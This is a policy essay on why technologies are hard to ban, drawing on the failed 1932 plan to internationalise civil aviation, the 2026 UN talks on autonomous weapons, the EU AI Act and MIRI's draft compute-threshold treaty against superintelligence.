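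Abolishing air forces would not have removed this fear, because a country could put bombs on its airliners. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) reports that P.R.C. Groves, a British air expert, had raised the danger in 1922. By 1932 the conference's air commission agreed that any limit on military aircraft depended on preventing the misuse of civilian ones.

France proposed a solution in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Only international bodies called Air Transport Unions could own large transport aircraft. The unions would choose the routes and hire international companies to fly them, with pilots from the member countries. Countries could keep smaller civilian aircraft. If a war began, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, could requisition the unions' aircraft, and member states would promise not to seize them.

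France left blank the weight above which an aircraft would become international property. It also conceded that weight alone might not show whether an aircraft could serve as a bomber, and that the rule might need to limit engine power too. Compute thresholds for AI raise the same problem, because they measure compute, which is easier to count than the danger a system poses.

British writers went further. One committee wanted a single company, World Airways, to own every civilian aircraft and aerodrome, with no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, proposed an international force of a thousand fighter planes to intercept airliners converted for military use. He estimated that it would cost £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on its air forces.

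Governments never agreed to put civil aviation under international control. In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, argued that air forces could not be abolished without it, but the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*. In April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared that international control outside Europe faced "insuperable difficulties". The other governments did not agree on it either, the British foreign secretary, John Simon, told Parliament (Hansard, 1934). He knew of no government that had openly opposed abolishing military aviation, but governments generally accepted that abolition was impractical without an effective check on civilian aircraft.

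By then Hitler had taken Germany out of the conference. Earlier, some governments might have accepted international airlines in return for safety from bombing, but few would give up their own aircraft while Germany rearmed outside the agreement. Objections about sovereignty had been strong even before Germany left. Holman describes critics who thought an international air force would first require a European or world government, and supporters who disagreed about whether it should bomb an aggressor or only shoot down its planes.

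Airlines' profits had little to do with the failure. Governments were subsidising many airlines, and France promised that its plan would reduce the subsidies. Harold Balfour, a Conservative member of parliament, objected instead that Britain could not give up its right to develop aviation for its own needs. The episode therefore supports the argument that dual use makes technologies hard to ban, because governments can refuse to share control of even an unprofitable industry if they expect it to matter in the next war. It does not support the claim that commercial benefits are the main obstacle.

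The fear that airliners could be converted into bombers had some basis. The Heinkel He 111, which bombed Britain in 1940, had first appeared in public as an airliner. But Noel Baker expected converted airliners to be much worse than purpose-built military aircraft, and he thought a modest defence could beat them. A general AI model may need much less conversion for military use than an airliner did.

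### Counting the technologies nobody built

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked more systematically for "technological temptations" that people resisted. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering (such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimated that people had given up benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more through this restraint. Strong social norms, backed by regulation, had held back development. Officials also had reason to be cautious, since people would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for a success.

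The main doubt about these cases is whether any particular person or company was strongly tempted to use the technology. Challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by a month and saved many lives, but a drug company would not necessarily have earned much more, so by Olson's logic none had much reason to fight for the trials. AI companies can charge for much of what they provide, which gives them far more reason to resist a ban than the companies in these cases had.

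Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives more examples of abandoned projects, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a 10-gigaton bomb. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered also ended without a bomb. Maas has a longer list of about 160 possible examples, many of which he says need further investigation.

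Maas argues that historians probably undercount restraint, because a weapon that nobody built leaves fewer traces than one that somebody used, and because people tend to assume that any abandoned technology would not have worked. Both points are reasonable, but a list of abandoned technologies can also make restraint seem more common than it is. Anyone who searches for such cases will find plenty, and estimating how often restraint succeeds requires also counting the tempting technologies that people built.

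Many of the cases may not be examples of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and missiles did the same job. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but their short range explains it at least as well. It also counts Japan's 250-year restriction on firearms as restraint, although Japanese farmers kept guns to protect their crops. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but other organisations continued to work on AI.

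Past technologies were easier to restrain when they took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. In 2022, Maas thought AI largely lacked these features. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, at least in the United States, but AI now earns far more money.

### Five conditions compared

The table scores each case on five conditions that made prohibition easier. The scores are rough judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with several of them.

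| Case or target | Good substitutes | Few producers | Clear line | Visible harm | Small forgone profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Phased out worldwide |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Banned by treaty |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Banned in many countries |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned in 1973, repeal proposed |
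| Civil aviation in 1932 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No agreement |
| All AI | No | No | No | Partly | No | |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | |
| Superintelligence | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | |

CFCs get a "yes" for small forgone profit because the largest producers expected to earn more from substitutes, though smaller producers stood to lose. Armies could replace autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones, but only where an enemy could not jam the radio link. Superintelligence has few potential producers for now, though cheaper training could add more. A treaty on superintelligence could set its limit with a compute threshold, which would be measurable but imprecise.

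An outright ban on AI scores worst, and it resembles the plan to control civil aviation more than the Montreal Protocol. A ban on superintelligence has better prospects, but the profits investors expect from superintelligence are a serious obstacle. Falkner also points out that CFC producers controlled the technology that made further cuts practical. Frontier AI companies have similar technical knowledge but much less financial reason to use it to support a ban.

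The five conditions leave out rivalry between states, which did more than commerce to defeat the aviation plan. DuPont feared that a treaty might favour its European competitors, but no government thought that giving up CFCs would expose it to attack. Governments do fear that giving up autonomous weapons or superintelligence would expose them, so a treaty on either would need more than compensation for companies.

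Visible harm is the condition that can change fastest. Scientists had been slowly debating the threat to the ozone layer, but governments signed a treaty just over two years after the ozone hole was reported, before scientists had settled what caused it. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect if it was bad enough to frighten governments but not so bad that a treaty would come too late.

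## What have governments agreed to prohibit in AI so far?

Governments have banned some civilian uses of AI, most extensively in the European Union, but no treaty bans a specifically military use. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 only to spend two more years working on a text that may not be binding. This slow progress suggests that lost profits are not the main obstacle to restricting AI, since a rule about weapons would not restrict commercial AI.

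### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds or fails depending on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it is cruel to soldiers, kills civilians indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Bullets that leave glass shards in the body, where X-rays cannot find them, are cruel but give armies no special advantage. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most states have renounced gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, because the bombs are much more useful to them.

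Whether a ban is feasible depends on whether everyone understands what it forbids, whether armies can reliably obey it, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to join. Armies sometimes break rules they want to keep. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that mistook a bus for a troop carrier could set off similar retaliation.

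Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Armies used gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. States mostly comply because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the rules, the other almost always did too.

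### A two-tier plan for autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon, as they did to ban blinding lasers. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

Many governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person decided beforehand what kind of target it should look for.

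The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would also agree not to make, store or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. For other autonomous weapons, states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. Someone should be able to switch the weapon off in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement.

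The prohibitions add little to existing law. International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever technology an army uses. The Red Cross wanted to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for much the same, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). A ban on targeting people would rule out a drone that picks out enemy soldiers by itself, even if it never hit a civilian.

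The experts adopted a weaker text in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegates listed what the text had lost, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Brazil regretted that the final version did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement for a human to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the absence of legal reviews of modified weapons and of any mention of predictability and reliability. Austria blamed the losses on a few delegations that had demanded last-minute changes.

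Austria did not name the United States or Russia, but Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute blamed them for weakening the text, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts still kept a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. They also kept a shared description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegation said the group had long failed to agree on. That description makes a future rule clearer but doesn't give armies a new reason to want one.

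### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. They arrived with very different plans.

| Who | What they wanted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a protocol | Binding |
| The conference's Swiss chair | Two years of negotiations on a protocol | Binding |
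| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations on an "instrument" | Left open |
| United States | Five years of talks | Non-binding |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions | None needed |
| What the conference agreed | Two years to "elaborate" an instrument | Left open |

China's position was less clear. At the September meeting, it supported new rules for emerging technologies but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

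A large majority of governments wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, Edwards reported. Halfway through the conference, the group published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist more cautiously describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The countries against include some of the world's biggest arms producers, so a count of governments understates the opposition's importance.

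Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

- A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 began with the support of a clear majority.
- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
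- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that were removed that night. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings is partly second-hand. Jurist also reports that American and Russian opposition prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations.

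A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the convention five years later. The 2026 mandate, however, mentions only an instrument, not a convention. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, but any member can then block a binding version.

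The UN talks on AI killer robots have made some progress. Their previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument, according to the United Nations (2025). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument.

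If Lamberth and Scharre are right about legal status, campaigners may be too worried about whether the text is binding. A voluntary rule that Russia, the United States and China all followed could do more than a treaty without them. Singapore similarly said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because armies cannot reciprocate restraint if nobody has agreed what to refrain from.

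The consensus rule made it easy for Russia to block a negotiation, but it does not explain why Russia wanted to. Under the same rule, governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, when no major army depended on them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the convention, as campaigners against land mines and cluster munitions did. Both campaigns produced treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either.

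### Did the objectors have commercial or military reasons?

The governments that opposed binding rules gave military and legal reasons. Russia told the September meeting that the convention should balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests", according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm of war. The United States argued that existing law already provides a framework and that states should share their practices voluntarily. The Straits Times reports that Israel also considers existing law sufficient.

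Russia's claim about reducing harm could be right, since a weapon that aims more accurately might kill fewer bystanders. Campaigners reply that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a mistake. Better evidence on accuracy might settle part of this disagreement but would not affect the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

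Commercial concerns hardly came up in the September session on autonomous weapons. Of the 26 member states that spoke on the subject, only India asked for protection of civilian technology. It wanted any framework to avoid impeding "legitimate research, development and peaceful use", and warned against stigmatising new technologies. India also asked for more time to deliberate and said that countries face different security situations.

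In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that measures under the convention should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to them. The draft of December 2025 has no such clause. It mentions business only in a line allowing states to consider "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when they exchange information about legal reviews of weapons.

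Civilian developers need little protection beyond that, because the draft covers technology only when it is part of a weapon. The rules would not apply to a company selling image-recognition software to farmers and car makers. A peaceful-use clause like the one in the nuclear treaty would matter more if governments tried to restrict the software itself.

Diplomats might have had unstated commercial motives. Few would defend arms makers' profits in a meeting about civilian deaths, and a government that wants to keep a weapon may also want to export it. But a narrow rule failed even though most AI companies had no reason to object to it. Advocates of narrow treaties are right that such treaties avoid much commercial opposition, but they underestimate how firmly governments will defend a weapon they want.

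Opposition to a ban may harden as armies come to rely on these weapons. The Straits Times reports that armies have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Lamberth and Scharre think weapons are easier to ban before armies depend on them for defence, so two more years of talks may make a ban harder to achieve.

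Russia and other opponents also want to keep the talks where they have a veto. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the convention the "only optimal" forum because it includes all the main states developing the technology. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been much more favourable to new rules. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging the convention's members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution is not binding, so these states gave up nothing by supporting it.

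### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some governments have made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle, according to the White House. These were political statements, with no inspections or penalties.

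Governments give up less by making this promise than they would by renouncing autonomous weapons. The table compares the two using Lamberth and Scharre's factors, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, especially where jamming cuts off remote control | Low for most governments |
| Perceived horror | High for many governments, though Russia sees humanitarian benefits | Very high |
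| Clarity of the rule | Shared description, but no agreed limit on autonomy | Clear for the final decision, unclear for the advice behind it |
| Ease of checking | Poor | Poor |
| States that must join | Dozens | Nine |

A government has little reason to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Perimeter that could help launch a retaliatory strike if Soviet commanders were dead, although officers in a bunker still had a part in the decision.

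A promise about the final decision also allows AI in every step before it. A model could sort satellite warnings, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide could simply approve it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably could not observe what role AI played in nuclear command, so each government would have to trust what the other said.

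The United States and China went further in November 2026, at least in what they said. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

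These versions are different commitments. China's could apply to civilian AI as well as to weapons. Bessent's covers all military decisions, which is much broader than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than human control. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a computer's list of targets would meet that requirement. In the same month, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the US government had earlier rejected Anthropic's attempt to exclude such weapons from its military contract.

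The two governments now have more opportunities to settle what they meant. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, even if neither side agrees to give up any weapons.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments have found it easier to agree on principles for using military AI than on giving anything up. In 2023 the US State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. Those that did promised, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep a way to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

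The February 2023 version of the US State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The department dropped the statement from the version it opened for endorsement that November. Most of the countries that endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the statement would have applied to few of them.

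A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. China and the United States both backed a call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. The following year in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves if their rivals do not.

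Some governments may have refused simply because they dislike having other countries set standards for their armed forces. The dangers of inspection are an unlikely reason, because the declaration had no inspectors, and legal obligation cannot have been the reason, because signing created no legal duty.

### What the European Union has banned

The European Union has gone much further in prohibiting civilian uses. Its AI Act of 2024 has banned a list of practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes:

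- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality;
- collecting face pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
- judging people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons;
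- live face recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person.

All of these rules ban particular uses of AI. An employer may not install a camera to detect whether staff are bored, but a lorry company may use similar technology to detect when a driver is falling asleep. European legislators only had to decide where people should be free of emotion recognition, not whether the technology itself was good or bad.

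On 2 December 2026 the EU also began prohibiting "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Commission. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too. Other image generators remain legal, so the ban has very little effect on most AI companies.

The EU was more hesitant about rules that would affect many businesses. The amendment that added the nudification ban also postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that help employers choose staff, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. These duties leave the products legal but require their makers to manage risks and keep records. The delay fits the claim that commercial interests make AI hard to restrict, and shows that even regulation short of a ban can meet resistance.

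The AI Act does not cover AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. An army could therefore use emotion recognition on prisoners without breaking the act, though other laws might forbid it. If a company sells the same system to employers, the act applies to those sales.

This exemption means the EU doesn't have to inspect military AI. Regulators only need to know whether a system has a civilian use, and they can demand documents from the company that sells it. They also work within one legal system, among countries that are not preparing to fight each other. Governments and the European Parliament adopted the act by majority vote, so no single country could have blocked it the way Russia blocked the negotiations in Geneva.

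The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a broader treaty on AI in 2024. It also excludes national defence, and it only requires governments to consider whether some uses need a ban. Europe's two main AI laws therefore regulate civilian uses but not military ones, which is the reverse of the nuclear bargain.

### The difference between small bans and easy ones

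Governments have banned uses of AI when few companies profited from them and no army needed them. Proposing a narrow ban was not enough for autonomous weapons, which are a small part of AI but a valuable one. Russia and the United States would not agree to negotiate a binding limit on them. Treaty designers may do better to target uses that armies don't much want, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, than to make a ban as narrow as possible.

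No government has formally proposed a treaty banning AI as a whole. Diplomats' reluctance to ban a single kind of weapon suggests that most would refuse one. A ban on superintelligence is harder to predict, because governments may disagree about whether superintelligence would be useful to them. If they expect it to win wars, Lamberth and Scharre's account implies that they will defend it as firmly as they defend nuclear weapons. If they come to believe that nobody could control it, they would see little value in it, even for the country that built it first.

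## What could a treaty prohibit while leaving commercial AI legal?

A treaty could restrict how military machines behave, what people use AI for, which weapons they build, or how much compute developers use to train new models, while leaving commercial AI legal. Rules about weapons would cost AI companies very little, but they would not stop anyone from building a system too powerful to control. A limit on training compute might prevent that, but it would take away much of the progress that companies and their investors expect.

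| Design | Example | What stays legal | Who loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on behaviour | How armed robot ships approach other vessels | All AI, including in weapons | Navies, slightly | A software update changes the behaviour |
| Use ban | No AI cyberattacks on power grids | Every other use | Governments that want to make such attacks | Victims cannot prove who attacked, or how |
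| Limit on visible hardware | No armed small drones | All software and all unarmed drones | Armies and arms makers | Soldiers arm civilian drones |
| Limit on training | No new models above a set amount of compute | Existing models and smaller new ones | AI developers, chip makers and future customers | Developers learn to do more with less compute |

### Behaviour, uses and hardware

Armed forces could agree on how autonomous machines should behave without agreeing on how to program them. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for uncrewed ships that sail close to other vessels, including how an armed ship should signal that it is about to use force. Nearby crews could see whether the ship followed the rules. But a navy could reprogram its ships overnight, so such rules are better at preventing accidents in peacetime than at restraining a navy that has decided to fight.

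*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the United States and China promise never to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and healthcare networks. This would be an early step towards a much stricter treaty. Security companies could still use AI to find flaws in software. But the victim of an attack might be unable to prove who was responsible, or that AI was involved.

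Careless wording can also defeat a use ban. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically legal because the gas came from canisters. An AI treaty that named particular techniques would be open to the same evasion. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting weapons designed for a particular purpose, but then other governments have to show what a weapon's designers intended.

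A treaty could limit visible hardware, which would avoid questions about software and intentions. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones instead of only "smart" ones. Farmers and film crews could then keep their unarmed drones, and companies could sell any software they liked. But armies would also have to give up armed remote-controlled drones, which both sides in Ukraine depend on. That would make the wider ban harder for armies to accept, although it would be easier to check. Soldiers could still break it by fixing a grenade to a consumer drone.

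All these rules concern what armies and governments do with AI. They would not apply to a company that trained an uncontrollable model in its own data centre and never sold it, which is why people who worry about superintelligence want to limit training.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the most detailed proposals of this kind. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

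| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Legal |
| New training up to 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval |
| New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| Further training of models older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Legal only at declared, monitored sites |

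Anyone training a model between the two main thresholds would first have to submit the training code and data to a new international body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an official list. An inspector from either country could therefore delay a product from a company in the other. Businesses would probably dislike this more than the threshold.

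The draft allows exemptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, so a hospital supplier could keep improving a model that reads scans. Exemptions would make the treaty much easier for industry to accept, but they would also give developers a reason to describe general models as medical ones.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They set thresholds on training compute instead because it is easier to define and measure. They compare these thresholds to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty shows that governments can agree on a number. However, the size of an explosion is a fairly direct measure of what a bomb can do, while two models trained with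 the same compute can have very different abilities.

### Why 16 chips?

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow for anyone outside the monitored sites. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, since chips often have to wait for data. Sixteen of them would do

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

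At that speed, 10^22 operations take about 18 days and 10^24 take about five years. An owner of 16 chips could therefore train a small model in a few weeks, but reaching the banned amount of computation would take so long that the chips would be out of date before the model was finished.

Scher and colleagues instead assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and get 50% of its capacity. Under these assumptions, the times fall to about a week and two years, and a patient government might be willing to wait two years.

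It might also divide the work among small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. On the slower assumptions, they could together do 10^24 operations in 18 days if their owner could make them cooperate efficiently over ordinary connections. The draft prohibits networking small groups of chips for this purpose and bans research on training methods that would make it easier. Inspectors would still have to find the groups, and Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate.

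### What businesses would lose

Many companies had already exceeded the limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, four times what the treaty would allow. They also counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. The treaty would let all of these models stay in service, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could prevent people from using those.

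Businesses would therefore mainly lose future improvements in AI. An office that uses a chatbot to write letters could keep using it, and firms that had not yet adopted AI could still do so. The existing models would slowly become dated, though. Developers could train them further, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of what R1 took. That might be enough to teach a model about recent events, but probably not to make it much more capable.

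AI developers would lose much more than their customers would, because investors value them largely for models they have not built yet. Running existing models takes a great many chips, so chip makers could still sell replacements as those wear out. But the draft treaty would ban research into faster AI chips and allow the coalition to cap yearly production. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead.

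The commercial cost of a compute limit would also depend on when governments signed the treaty. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest models would use 25 times as much compute after a two-year delay, while the limit in the draft stayed the same. Governments might then raise the limit, but that would permit systems the draft was meant to prevent.

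Delay also threatens the rule that existing AI stays legal. Scher and colleagues thought it safe to let people run the models of August 2025, because these did not seem able to do much to bring about superintelligence. Barnett argues that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use it as well. That would be far harder, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. He estimates that the biggest freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, so people who own that many chips could run them outside any monitored site.

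Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. If they are right, governments may not have long to agree on a treaty that keeps today's commercial AI legal.

### How quickly the limits would go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict every year, because developers find better methods and better data and so need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

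years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for r, and the table also includes a middle estimate. Its last column shows the compute a developer would have needed at the start of the treaty to match a legal run of 10^24 FLOP two years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | What 10^24 FLOP could match after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9 × 10^24 |
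| 10 times | 1 year | 10^26 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could legally train a model better than R1 within two years. Hardware is improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. With both kinds of improvement, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall nearly fourfold a year.

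The range is wide because the evidence is poor. The figure of 3 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only their initial training. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median trend it found was only 16, and its forecast for the following year was about 20. The post measured how quickly developers matched abilities that other models already had, which may be easier than reaching new ones.

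Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the middle figure as its best guess, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on the tests researchers use to compare them. Some estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. One critic argued that this assumption alone could make estimates of the rate nine times too high.

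A limit on compute might also slow improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in how developers build and train language models, both of which help large models far more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If progress depends on scale in this way, developers who cannot train bigger models will also find fewer efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, so they are weak evidence about how a treaty would work.

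Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the progress, which would be worse for a treaty. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. An early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. If a treaty left today's largest models in service, developers could still use them to train new small ones. The draft could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques for monitored training, but training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval.

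### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict research as well as limit training. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and eventually people could train a dangerous model on a home computer. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the coalition would have to cut its limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within two years, which would ban the medium-sized models that the draft allows companies to train. A sudden discovery could be worse than steady progress, since the transformer alone saved developers as much compute as about two years of ordinary improvements.

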